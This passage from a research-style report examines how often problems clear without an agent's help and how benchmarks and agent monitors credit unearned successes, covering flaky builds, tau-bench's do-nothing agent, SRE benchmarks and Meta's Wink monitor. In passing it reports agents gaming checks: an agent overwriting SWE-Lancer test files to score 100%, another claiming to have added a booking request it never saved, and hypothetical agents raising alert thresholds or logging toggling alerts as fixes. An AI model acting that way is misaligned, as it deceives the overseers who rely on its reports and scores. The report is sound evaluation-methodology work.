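If engineers' fixes have a half-life of one hour, a share of 19.7% implies an unaided half-life of about four hours, so p0 would be 50% after four hours and 98% after a day. If instead 19.7% of incidents recover within minutes and the others never do, p0 would still be 19.7% after a day. The engineers' notes would look the same in both cases. The true p0 after a day is presumably between 19.7% and 98%, since configuration problems caused 24.5% of the incidents and code bugs 21.5%, and neither usually corrects itself.

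There is some bias in the other direction. A few of the recoveries may not have been real, because a fault can persist after the monitoring system stops detecting it.

An agent has to respond to an alarm before anyone knows whether it is false, so false alarms matter here, even though it makes sense to remove them from a study of failures. In Chen and colleagues' wider set of generative-AI incidents, automatic monitors reported 61.7%, of which 11.0% were false alarms, and people reported 38.3%, of which 6.6% were false alarms. Overall, about 9% were false alarms. If 19.7% of the genuine incidents also recovered by themselves, about 27% of all the incidents would have ended without a repair, but this estimate is rough because the 19.7% comes only from high-severity incidents.

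### Failed builds

When programmers change software, a server usually compiles the new version and tests it. Each run is a *build*, which consists of one or more *jobs*. A job is *flaky* if it sometimes fails and sometimes passes on the same code. If a coding agent edits the program after a flaky failure and reruns the job, the job may pass even if the edit did nothing. The natural comparison is rerunning the job without an edit, so p0 here is the share of failed jobs that pass on a rerun.

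*On the Diagnosis of Flaky Job Failures* (Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam, 2025) covers 31,058 failed jobs from 80 projects at TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company. Failures were counted as flaky if developers had rerun the job on the same version of the code and it had passed at least once. By this test, 7,763 of the failures (25%) were flaky. For example, some jobs failed because a server was overloaded and passed once the load had dropped.

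The 25% could be too low or too high. Developers never reran some of the failed jobs, and these counted as not flaky even if they would have passed, which makes the figure too low. But a job can also pass with the same code because somebody fixed a problem elsewhere, and counting it as flaky makes the figure too high. Aïdasso and colleagues identified the cause of 4,511 flaky failures, and 14.92% of these came from missing or incorrect environment variables, which are settings stored outside the code. Such a job normally passes only after somebody corrects the setting. Excluding these failures would lower the 25% to about 21%.

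*Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) reports a much higher figure. Across 1,960 open-source Java projects, 67.73% of the builds that developers chose to rerun were flaky. But developers tend to rerun a build when they suspect that the failure has nothing to do with their code, so this is far too high an estimate for failed builds in general. Only 3.2% of the 4.9 million builds were rerun, and about two thirds of those had been waiting for a project's maintainers to approve them. Ge and Zhang excluded these, so the 67.73% applies to only about 1.1% of all builds.

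To get better evidence, they took the failed jobs in ten of the projects that hadn't passed on a developer's rerun, including those that nobody had rerun, and ran each one up to ten more times. Of the 61,350 failed jobs in those projects, 4,193 (about 7%) passed at some point. The share is 11% without one project that supplied nearly half of the failures.

Ten reruns missed some flaky jobs. Ge and Zhang inspected 50 jobs that had failed all ten and judged 4 of them flaky. If 8% of all such jobs were flaky, the overall flaky share would be about 14% instead of 7%, though 50 is a small sample. The 7% is more relevant to crediting an agent, because a job that fails ten reruns in a row would be unlikely to pass by luck just after the agent's edit.

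### Agents' own mistakes

Anyone running a monitor that warns agents about their mistakes needs to know how many the agents would have corrected without a warning. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReInBench, a dataset built to find out, with 1,403 errors from 1,259 recorded runs. Most of the runs come from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer for tasks such as editing a spreadsheet, and the rest come from tasks on websites.

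Two language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, separately annotated the runs. For each error, they marked where it began, where the agent noticed it (if it did), and where the agent recovered. They also specified what observable state would prove the error was gone. Three researchers then independently checked every annotation. Where the models had disagreed, the researchers reviewed the whole run together until they reached a consensus. In one run, an agent searching for flights selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and typed "SEA" into it at step 4. It noticed the mistake at step 5 and reopened the airline's website at step 8 to continue the search.

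Agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors in OSWorld tasks (54.8%) and 66 of 201 in web tasks (32.8%). The median recovery took two steps in OSWorld and three on the web, but the slowest took 78 steps in OSWorld and 48 on the web. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent showed no sign of noticing its mistake. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages without learning anything new, then buy the right product.

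These recoveries happened without outside help, but the agent kept working throughout, and any retries built into it count as its own efforts. The recovery rate can therefore serve as p0 when crediting a monitor that advises the agent, but not when crediting the agent itself.

The rate also depends on the model behind the agent:

| Model | Errors | Recovered | Share | Share on tasks where all three OSWorld models made errors |
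|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (OSWorld) | 588 | 268 | 45.6% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (OSWorld) | 343 | 226 | 65.9% | 64.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 (OSWorld) | 271 | 165 | 60.9% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5 (web) | 201 | 66 | 32.8% | |

Suppose a company credits a useless monitor with every error that goes away. If the company replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the monitor's apparent success rate will rise by about 20 percentage points. Both models are now well behind the best ones. If newer models recover on their own even more often, monitors today get more unearned credit.

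"Not recovered" means only that the agent hadn't recovered by the end of the recorded run, so longer runs might have produced more recoveries. The lack of screenshots in the web recordings may also have hidden some recoveries, which could explain part of the gap between web and OSWorld tasks. But Duan and colleagues counted a new error whenever an agent recovered and then repeated its mistake, so an agent that keeps making and correcting the same mistake adds several recoveries to the total. This may matter because after recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of other types.

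Agents can also recover from an error and still fail the task. They completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, compared with 20.6% where they recovered from none and 18.0% where they recovered from only some. Part of this difference may arise because easy tasks make both recovery and completion more likely. Whatever the reason for the difference, an operator who counts completed tasks can't use the 54.8% as p0.

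A monitor could avoid much unearned credit if it knew which errors were going to persist. Duan and colleagues built a method called ReCoF to predict this at the moment an error occurs, from the goal of the task and up to five recent steps. It combines classifiers trained on earlier errors with a language model's verdict on the current one. They tested it on 238 OSWorld errors from tasks that it hadn't seen in training. The first row of this table, which follows from their published scores, shows how often someone would be right by predicting recovery every time:

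| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct if the prediction is always "will recover" | 56% | 63% | 67% |
| Correct predictions by ReCoF | 74% | 77% | 77% |
| Persistent errors that ReCoF identified | 75% | 64% | 59% |

The researchers' preferred measure is Macro-F1, which gives equal weight to predicting recovery and predicting persistence, and penalises both missed cases and false positives. ReCoF's Macro-F1 was 73% to 74% for all three models, between 1 and 11 points above the best competing method. This is a real improvement on guessing, but ReCoF still missed about two in five of Kimi K2.5's persistent errors. In the test, ReCoF was also given the location of each error, whereas a live monitor would have to find the error first.

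### Why p0 has no single value

None of these percentages can serve as p0 for agents in general, because p0 depends on the type of problem, the time allowed and what triggers the agent.

Ge and Zhang applied the same rerun rule to all ten Java projects, and the flaky share of failed jobs ranged from 1.19% to 31.73%. Whether a rerun was enough also depended on the cause. Of the flaky failures they examined closely, a rerun cleared all 15 that came from network trouble, but 33 of the 35 that came from settings outside the code needed someone to do more, such as renew an expired access token or add a missing label. Similarly, untreated patients with nausea improved a lot, but those with insomnia didn't.

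Allowing more time raises p0, as in the earlier example of the checking window, and so does allowing more reruns of a build. Of the Java builds that developers reran, about 48% changed their result after one rerun, and 68% did after as many reruns as the developers were willing to try. A few took 20 reruns to change. If an agent may run the tests five times before reporting success, the comparison therefore needs five runs too.

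How often problems clear without help depends partly on what triggers the alert, because a sensitive alert catches many problems that are about to end. One of Microsoft's monitors reports an incident when more than 4% of a service's calls have failed over the past hour. If it measured the past five minutes instead, it would report more brief faults, and more of its incidents would clear without help.

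Yang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems*, studied more than 4 million alerts from two years at Huawei Cloud. They describe *transient* alerts, which clear automatically within a set time, and *toggling* alerts, which fire and clear repeatedly. They blame alert rules that are too sensitive to ordinary fluctuations. Of the 18 engineers they surveyed, 17 said that these alerts affect their work. They don't report what share of the alerts were transient, so we can't estimate p0 from their study. An agent that responds to a toggling alert could log a success every time the alert clears, without fixing anything.

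*AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that some systems at a large internet company raise tens of thousands of alerts a day without any failure. On one machine, scheduled restarts set off a surge of alerts every night, nearly all of which presumably clear when the restarts finish. Other alerts stay on permanently because someone set the threshold too low. If success means a closed alert, p0 for these permanent alerts is close to zero even though nothing is wrong, and an agent could get full credit by raising the threshold.

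A better trigger lowers p0, but it can also make a good monitor look worse. In ReCoF's test, agents recovered from about 60% of all errors, but from only about 30% of those that ReCoF predicted would persist. Suppose a monitor's advice fixes half of the errors that would otherwise persist and does no harm. If the monitor intervenes on every error, 80 of every 100 interventions will end well, 20 of them because of the advice. If it intervenes only when ReCoF predicts that the error will persist, and its advice works as well on those errors, 65 of every 100 will end well, 35 of them because of the advice. The monitor's recorded success rate falls by 15 percentage points, even though a larger share of its interventions help.

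## Whether benchmark checks exclude unearned successes

Benchmarks should avoid most of these difficulties. Their builders create every problem, so they can choose problems that don't clear unaided and make sure that nobody else fixes them. If the verifier can also distinguish a repaired problem from an untouched one, p0 is zero and the agent deserves credit for every success. The simplest way to check this is to run an agent that does nothing, because the share of tasks it passes is the benchmark's p0.

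### A do-nothing agent on τ-bench

τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench") tests how well AI agents serve the customers of a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records in a database, within the company's rules. The original release had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. After each conversation, the verifier compares the database with the state it should be in. For some tasks, it also looks for required text in the agent's replies.

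Some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and refuse the request. Refusing changes nothing in the database, so an unchanged database counts as correct. An agent that never answers the customer also passes, because it leaves the database unchanged too.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that did nothing. It passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed only 35% of the airline tasks, so it must have failed some that the do-nothing agent passed, presumably by making changes it should have refused to make.

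Another trivial agent answered every customer with the entire contents of the database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, a few more than the previous agent, because its output contained the text those additional tasks required.

Zhu and colleagues drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help developers avoid such faults. Its two main principles are that only an agent with the skill being tested should be able to complete a task, and that the verifier should pass an attempt only if the agent completed the task. For verifiers that compare stored records, the checklist recommends a target complex enough that trivial changes are unlikely to reach it, and a comparison that includes records the agent had no reason to touch. It also recommends that developers publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Nine of the ten benchmarks that Zhu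 and colleagues assessed lacked such a score, and the tenth, GAIA, included a search engine's score.

A low do-nothing score doesn't prove that a benchmark is sound. Running a do-nothing agent on SWE-Lancer, which tests freelance programming work, wouldn't have revealed that an agent could overwrite the test files with a test that always passes and score 100% without completing any task.

### Patching and pruning the tasks

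The software page for UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* announces a patch that stops a do-nothing agent from scoring as high as 38%. (The announcement is dated June 2024, evidently a mistake for 2025.) The page gives no details of the change, but one possible fix would be to count a refusal as a success only if the agent had looked up the booking and told the customer no.

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which publishes agents' scores on several benchmarks, later found other faults in the airline tasks. Its page for the full set, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems. A second page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, gives scores on the other 26. The highest accuracy is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on those 26.

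HAL excluded tasks for reasons including wrong passenger details in the answer key, ambiguous instructions, and answers that break the airline's own policy, but not because a do-nothing agent passed them. The remaining 26 tasks could therefore include anywhere from none to all 19 of those the do-nothing agent passed, and HAL reports no do-nothing score that would show how many.

Correcting an answer key can raise the do-nothing score. For some of the excluded tasks, the answer key required the agent to cancel a flight that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel. The correct action is to leave the booking alone, which a do-nothing agent does. HAL avoided this problem by dropping the tasks, but the maintainers of τ-bench released corrected task sets in March 2026 as part of a new version, τ³-bench. Anyone who corrects a benchmark this way should run the do-nothing agent again.

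### Why flagging is better than subtracting

HAL's older leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, gives a score of 54% for two models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. If HAL used the unpatched verifier, the corrected score from the first section of this report is

(0.54 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.16 / 0.62 ≈ 26%

This correction is a useful warning about the 54%, but a poor measure of either model. Half of the leaderboard's 26 entries scored below 38%, so their corrected scores would be negative. One GPT-4.1 entry scored 36%, which becomes −3%, although GPT-4.1 probably completed some of the tasks that needed a change.

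Subtracting gives an agent no credit for the 19 tasks that a do-nothing agent passes. But an agent that checks the ticket and correctly refuses a refund has done its job, and it deserves credit for that. Subtracting also hides the difference between an agent that rarely acts and one that acts too often. These two invented agents both pass 27 of the 50 tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
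| Passed, of the 31 tasks a do-nothing agent fails | 8 | 20 |
| Passed, of the 19 tasks a do-nothing agent passes | 19 | 7 |
| Raw score | 54% | 54% |
| Corrected score | 26% | 26% |

Agent A, with 8 rescues and no harms, has the same net gain as Agent B, which has 20 rescues and 12 harms, such as refunds it shouldn't have given. A benchmark can count rescues and harms separately because, unlike in a live service, anyone can run the same task with the agent and with a do-nothing agent.

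It is therefore better to flag the 19 tasks and report them separately. The airline would learn that Agent A can't do most of the work and that Agent B needs stricter limits on refunds. The verifier could also require more evidence on the flagged tasks, such as a record that the agent looked up the booking and gave the customer the right reason for the refusal.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, make a related criticism of benchmarks that check only the final state, where an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that verified it first. They also object that benchmarks don't label the situations in which an agent should hold back, so nobody can measure whether it held back for a good reason. Labeling the tasks that call for refusal would be a first step toward measuring this.

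A stricter rule would reject any task that a do-nothing agent can pass. This would guarantee a p0 of zero, but deleting such tasks from τ-bench would remove most of its tests of whether an agent can refuse a request. An agent that approved every refund would then score higher than it should. Developers can keep these tasks and still follow the rule if they change the verifier so that an agent that does nothing fails.

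### Comparing the records with the agent's account

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a way to exclude unearned successes. ThinkingBox runs agents on 507 business tasks in areas such as travel, retail and car insurance. In one task, a customer wants a quiet hotel room, away from the elevators and ice machines. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the booking's request field is still empty. Someone who read only the conversation would probably pass this run, but ThinkingBox fails it because its verifier checks the stored booking.

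Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of known records, and the agent can change them only through the tools it is given, so it can't get credit for a colleague's work. In the quiet-room task, the request field starts empty and a support ticket starts open. To pass, the agent must add the request to the booking and mark the ticket as solved with the correct resolution, so an agent that did nothing would fail both checks.

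A ticket would also solve τ-bench's problem with refusals. When the agent should refuse a request, the booking should stay unchanged, but the agent should close the ticket with a note saying that it refused and why. An agent that ignored the customer would leave the ticket open and fail.

*Agent-Diff* (2026) also checks stored data, in 224 tasks that use workplace software such as Slack and Google Calendar. It defines success as the expected change in state between the start and end of the run. An agent that does nothing can pass such a check only if no change is expected.

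Microsoft doesn't report a ThinkingBox score for an agent that does nothing. The score would probably be low, judging by the quiet-room task, but other tasks may have different targets. Measuring it would take little compute, since the agent would make no calls to a language model.

Microsoft ran each model 20 times on every task. GPT-5.4, the best of the 12 models tested, passed 65% of its runs but passed all 20 attempts on only 25% of the tasks. Repetition helps expose lucky successes, but it doesn't expose tasks that pass by default, because a do-nothing agent passes the same tasks every time. On τ-bench, the do-nothing agent scores 38% whether it has to pass once or 20 times in a row, so requiring more consistency makes it look better compared with real agents.

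### Tests that must fail first

Coding benchmarks can build the untreated comparison into each task. In SWE-bench, for example, agents must fix real bugs reported on GitHub. For each bug, the benchmark's builders take the tests that came with the developers' own fix, called the reference patch, and run them on the code before and after that patch. They keep the task only if at least one test fails before the patch and passes after it, so an agent that does nothing will fail. The agent's code must also pass the tests that passed both before and after the reference patch, which shows whether it has broken something else.

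Running a flaky test once before the patch and once after isn't enough to show that it tests the repair. Suppose a test passes 80% of the time whatever the code does. It will fail before the patch and pass after it with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, so about 160 out of 1,000 such tests would look valid. An agent that does nothing would pass each of those tests 80% of the time. If the benchmark's builders require five failures in a row before the patch and five passes in a row after it, the probability that such a test looks valid drops to 0.2⁵ × 0.8⁵, or about one in 10,000.

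The checklist therefore tells developers to prevent flaky results in tests that run a whole program. Zhu and colleagues criticize SWE-Lancer because its tests have fixed time limits, which could make a correct program fail on a slow machine.

A bad repair can pass even a reliable test. Zhu and colleagues describe a bug that kept seaborn, a charting package, from fitting a curve to data with missing values. The test data included a point with both coordinates missing. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each coordinate separately and stopped with an error if the two lists then had different lengths. It passed the test, but it would fail on any chart with a single missing coordinate. In SWE-bench Verified, a subset with human-vetted tests, agents can pass about 5% of tasks without fixing the reported bug.

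A do-nothing run can't reveal this fault, because the agent's patch did cause the test to go from failing to passing. Fixing the fault requires a better test.

### Faults in a running service

A repair to a running service is harder to check because the service keeps changing while the agent works. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 problems set in working copies of applications such as an online shop. Each problem includes at least one real defect, such as a wrong network port or a disk that returns errors. Clark and colleagues criticise benchmarks that inject only symptoms, such as dropped network traffic, because an agent can fix these only by switching off the tool that causes them.

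SREGym can also add noise, small disturbances that go away without help. Every five minutes, it can start two of these at random, each lasting two minutes. For example, an unrelated program may crash, and Kubernetes, the software that manages the application's programs, will restart it. An agent gets no credit for "repairing" this crash, because the verifier checks whether the original defect is gone and the whole application is healthy. Agents often pursued the wrong problem, and noise reduced the share of correct diagnoses for every agent tested, by 2 to 11 percentage points.

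SREGym scores diagnosis and repair separately. A language model compares the agent's diagnosis with the known cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions, and the diagnosis passes with seven or more. The model's verdict matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. Programs then examine the running application to judge the repair.

Repairs succeeded 68% to 89% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 22% to 62% after a wrong one, depending on the agent and the noise. Successes after a wrong diagnosis may still be earned, because some agents noticed that the failure was still there and kept trying. In runs without noise, one agent averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.9 after a correct one.

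Clark and colleagues don't report a run without an agent, so it's unknown how many of the 90 problems would have passed anyway. The number is probably small, since wrong ports and faulty disks don't correct themselves. But such a run would still be worthwhile, because Kubernetes restarts crashed programs automatically. A script that restarts everything would also be a useful sham action, since Clark and colleagues note that one can pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in an earlier benchmark, ITBench, by clearing the alert without fixing the defect.

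Some of SREGym's problems are overloads that sustain themselves after the original trigger has gone. For these, the verifier has to keep monitoring the system to distinguish a recovery from a temporary improvement. The SREGym paper doesn't state how long the monitoring lasts.

### Sixty overlapping faults

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a service that keeps breaking. Over an hour, the test system introduces about 60 faults, with about six active at once on average. It removes each fault after four to twelve minutes. The agent gets a turn every two minutes, with the full history of alerts, and has to work out which alerts belong together.

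Before including a fault made by changing code or settings, the researchers watch the service for five minutes without the change and five minutes with it. The expected error message must appear with the change and not without it. For a changed setting, they then restore the old value, repeat the whole test, and count only the second result. They also check that undoing the change clears the error.

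SRE-Marathon removes every fault on a schedule, so a verifier that checked only whether the symptom had gone would credit agents with many fixes they didn't make. Tian and colleagues therefore credit a repair only if the agent acted on a service that the fault could affect, and the symptom then disappeared and stayed away until the scheduled removal. In one run, the coding agent Claude Code made the right repair at minute 52, too late for it to take effect before the system removed the fault at minute 54. SRE-Marathon doesn't count this as a success, though an ordinary log would probably have recorded it as one.

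This rule includes a wait to check whether a fault persists, but the wait is sometimes short. In another run, an agent undid a faulty change at minute 65, the service recovered by minute 70, and the system removed the fault at minute 72. The repair had to last only two minutes, whereas three weeks seemed sensible for Microsoft's email service.

SRE-Marathon also includes a no-action run, with the same faults in the same order and no agent. Tian and colleagues use it to measure harm to users, by comparing the number of failed or slow requests with and without the agent. Of 19 combinations of method and model, 7 left users worse off than no agent would have. These are the results for some methods running on the model Kimi K2.5, plus Runbook, a set of fixed rules that uses no model:

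| Method | Actions in three runs | Faults repaired | Failed or slow requests, as a share of the no-action run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORBIT | 0 | 0% | 93% |
| OpsMem | 5 | 0% | 124% |
| OpenSRE | 30 | 0% | 100% |
| ReAct | 46 | 0.6% | 87% |
| RAG | 68 | 0% | 151% |
| Keep-agent | 69 | 1.7% | 92% |
| Runbook | 179 | 2.4% | 111% |

ORBIT took no actions, so its 93% must reflect ordinary variation between runs, and Keep-agent's 92% is therefore no evidence that Keep-agent helped. OpsMem's 124% suggests that the variation is even larger, unless one of its five actions did serious damage. Each agent's result depends on a single no-action recording. Several such recordings would show how large a difference must be to exceed ordinary variation.

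The low repair rates come partly from the heavy load and partly from the models, which Tian and colleagues acknowledge aren't the most capable available. In shorter runs with five faults that stayed until the end, ReAct repaired half of them, although those runs differed in other ways too.

Tian and colleagues don't use the no-action run to check the credited repairs. Several of these repairs followed an action on a service other than the faulty one. The action may have worked, because services depend on one another, but the symptom could also have disappeared by itself. The no-action run contains the same faults, so checking whether the symptom disappeared there too would help show which explanation is right.

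## What comparisons with and without the intervention found, and what they cost

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Meta uses to correct coding agents while they work. Every few steps, a language model reads what the agent has done so far and looks for three kinds of misbehaviour: departing from the user's instructions, getting stuck in loops, and repeatedly failing to use a tool correctly. When it finds one, the monitor adds advice to the agent's conversation, such as to stop rereading a file that hasn't changed.

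To judge whether the advice had worked, another model read the run up to that point and the next 15 steps. It counted a recovery if the agent stopped misbehaving and made clear progress. The model counted 4,723 recoveries in the 5,194 runs where Wink intervened once, or 90.93%.

This figure would be too high even if no agent ever recovered unaided. When the advice failed, Wink was likely to step in again, which moved the run into a separate group of 5,360 runs with a recovery rate of 79.07%. Across both groups, the rate is 84.9%. The researchers also checked some of the judging model's verdicts by hand and found that only about 86% of the recoveries it had counted were real, although it may have missed others because it treated doubtful cases as failures.

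### Why 91% isn't Wink's effect

Meta also ran two randomised comparisons, which found much smaller differences. In one, the monitor checked every run but gave advice in about half of them. It found misbehaviour in 18.61% of checks on runs without advice and 15.14% of checks on runs with advice. In the second, Meta switched Wink on for half of its live traffic for 15 days. With Wink on, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% with it off, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often per session.

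These differences are probably real, though the evidence for the first is weaker than it looks because the significance test treated 8,032 checks as independent. The checks came from only 1,470 runs, and an agent stuck in a loop can fail several in a row.

Wink's 90.93% and 4.2% figures measure different things, so the second is not a corrected version of the first, and subtracting one from the other does not give Wink's true effect. The 90.93% is a share of the runs that Wink flagged and advised. The 4.2% drop in the live trial is an average over all sessions, including those that needed no help, and Meta's classifiers had earlier found misbehaviour in only about 29% of runs. If flagged sessions account for 30% of all the times that engineers step in, and Wink has no effect on other sessions, an overall drop of 4.2% means a 14% drop in flagged sessions. If they account for 60%, it means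 a 7% drop. The outcomes also differ, because an agent can stop looping and still need an engineer later.

Nanda and colleagues don't report the share of flagged runs that recover without advice, which should be subtracted from Wink's recovery rate. They do say that some agents had already recovered by the time late advice arrived. Meta could probably have calculated the missing rate from recordings it already had. In the runs without advice, the monitor flagged misbehaviour about 720 times, and Meta could have used the same judging model to check the 15 steps after each flag for a recovery.

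In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this rate for their own monitor. They copied 200 runs just before Sentry gave advice, then continued each run once with the advice and once without it. The agent recovered in 60.5% of the runs with advice and 33.5% of those without, a net gain of 27 percentage points. If the advice never prevented a recovery, more than half of the recoveries in the advised runs would have happened without it. The recovery rate across all 939 failures that Sentry detected was higher, at 81.7%, partly because many of these were invalid commands, which are easy to correct.

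The results were similar on the benchmarks' own scores. The advice clearly helped on average, but it made no difference to the score in 101 of the 200 pairs. The advised copy scored higher in 74 pairs and lower in 25.

The 33.5% can't substitute for Wink's missing rate, because Ji and colleagues' agent used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on public benchmarks. When they tried a version of Wink with that model, the agent's average score rose from 0.17 to 0.26 on web shopping and slightly on tasks in everyday apps, but fell slightly on software bugs and from 0.42 to 0.37 on another set of web tasks.

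Some monitors return the agent to an earlier step to try again, and can be credited with fixes that another try alone would have produced. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) took 55 runs with wrong answers and restarted each from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. The agent succeeded 45% of the time when given a note naming the check its answer had failed, and 16% of the time without a note, so the note accounts for 29 of the 45 percentage points. Adding the checker's figures to the note did not improve the results, so the agent may have needed a reason to look again more than it needed the answer.

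### One run, continued twice

Xiao and colleagues also copied runs and continued them twice, in the simulation of household tasks from the first section of this report. They tested a fresh look at the surroundings both when the agent's latest observation was out of date and when it was correct. These are the results for the same 106 tasks:

| Agent's latest observation | Rescues | Harms | Change in success rate | 95% confidence interval |
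|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 6 | −3.8 points | −9.4 to 0.9 |
| Out of date | 17 | 10 | +6.6 points | −2.8 to 16.0 |

Both confidence intervals (the ranges of effects that fit the data reasonably well) include zero, so neither result establishes that the fresh look changes the average success rate. In a second set of 100 tasks, the changes were zero and +4 points. The pattern makes sense, since an agent with correct information has less to gain from looking again, but 106 tasks are too few to be sure.

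It is clearer that looking again changes what happens. The agent always picked its most likely next word, so without the fresh look each run would have gone the same way. But a small change in the text can change what such an agent goes on to do, whether or not the new information is useful. Xiao and colleagues therefore tried a sham action, in which the agent looked around but was not shown the result.

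The experiment compared the real look with the sham on 67 tasks, with the fresh look coming four steps after an outdated observation. The real look raised the success rate by 13.43 percentage points (nine tasks) and the sham by 10.45 (seven tasks). The sham rescued eight of the ten tasks that the real look rescued. In a direct comparison on 65 of these tasks, the real look was ahead by 3.1 points, with an interval from −4.6 to 10.8. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the new information helped, although anyone who saw only the real look would naturally have credited the information.

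It is unclear why a hidden look should help. It may have interrupted the agent when it was about to make a mistake. But interruption can't be the whole explanation, because asking the agent to rethink its plan gained only one task.

Xiao and colleagues then used their paired results to train a policy that decides when the agent should look again. The policy predicts the agent's chance of success with and without a fresh look, and triggers one only if the likely benefit outweighs the risk. In 300 test runs, it raised the success rate from 70.33% to 73.33%, a gain of 3 points (interval 0.67 to 5.67). It intervened in 49 runs, rescuing 11, harming 2 and leaving the result of the other 36 unchanged.

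A simpler policy of looking again whenever something seemed wrong intervened about as often and reached 72.33%. The one-point difference between the two policies could easily be chance. The researchers had hidden or replaced the agent's observation in three quarters of the test runs. If such faults are rarer in real use, the average gain will be smaller, though the policy did not intervene in any of the 75 runs with correct observations.

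### When interruptions do more harm than good

A high unaided success rate gives a monitor more chances to do damage, as well as more unearned credit. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, show this with a short formula. If a monitor rescues a share r of the runs that would have failed and spoils a share d of those that would have succeeded, then

net gain = (1 − p0) × r − p0 × d

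A monitor helps only if the agent's unaided failure rate is higher than d / (r + d), where r is the share of failing runs it rescues and d is the share of successful runs it spoils. If r is 20% and d is 10%, the threshold is 33%. Such a monitor raises the success rate by 5 percentage points when half of the runs would succeed unaided, but lowers it by 4 when 80% would.

Vasudev and colleagues tested a monitor that was good at predicting failure. Given one sample from a failing run and one from a successful run, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. Even so, on a set of questions that require several facts, it lowered the success rate of an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64.0% to 38.5% at best. Most of the damage in these tests came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer and abandoned it.

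An agent built on Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time when left alone, 51% when the monitor chose when to interrupt it, and 49% when a control interrupted it equally often at random moments. The timing hardly mattered because the interruption itself did the harm. Even a monitor that interrupted only the runs that were going to fail would have raised the success rate by only 4 to 8 points.

The monitor did help on the household tasks that Xiao and colleagues also used, where the best version raised the Qwen agent's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without a monitor before deploying it, and a pilot of 50 household tasks correctly predicted a gain. But a pilot this small gives only a rough estimate of harm when the agent rarely succeeds. The finding that the monitor spoiled 56% of successful runs rested on very few successes.

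How much an intervention helps also depends on the type of failure. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, compared about 720,000 runs of the same tasks under different settings. One setting reported errors back to the agent and allowed up to three retries. On a reading test, this rescued 76.9% of the failures that had left a visible error, nearly all of them badly formatted answers, but only 1.3% of the others. Always using this setting also turned success into failure on about 2 of every 100 tasks. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the error messages from that of the retries. Testing retries without messages, as Dubey did, would have separated them.

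### Machines that Microsoft left alone

*Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a system that predicts which machines in Microsoft's cloud are about to fail and tries to protect the customers' virtual machines running on them. It can stop placing new virtual machines on such a machine, move the existing ones elsewhere, or restart the underlying software. Microsoft couldn't run the same live machine twice to compare these responses, so it assigned different machines to different responses. In some trials, one of the options was "NoOp", which means doing nothing.

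For each type of warning, Narya assigned each machine to an option by the machine's identification number, as Deoxys later did. A machine kept the same option if the warning came back. Narya then counted the interruptions to customers' virtual machines, usually over 10 to 30 days.

The system started counting interruptions when it chose an option, not when the repair began. For example, if two groups of machines each suffer ten interruptions in the first hour and a repair takes an hour to start, counting from the start of the repair would leave out those ten interruptions for the repaired group but include them for the group left alone. The repair would then look better than inaction even if it had no effect.

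In its best-known result, Narya reduced interruptions by 26% in March 2020 compared with Microsoft's old fixed policy. Because the comparison was not with doing nothing, the 26% measures how much better Narya was at choosing repairs. Choosing the best available option every time would have reduced interruptions by 35%.

Two of the trials did include machines that Microsoft left alone. One of them tested a repair for a disk-controller error. In past records, 85% of machines with this error had failed within a week, most of them within hours. That puts p0 at about 15% after a week, so a repair had plenty of room to help. At first, though, machines that got the repair did not do clearly better than machines left alone. Many failed too quickly, or had disks in too poor a state, for Narya to move the virtual machines off them. The difference became statistically significant only after months.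 When the trial ended after 140 days, Levy and colleagues estimated that the repair prevented about 28% of the interruptions from this type of failure. An agent may therefore be able to fix only a minority of cases even when p0 is low.

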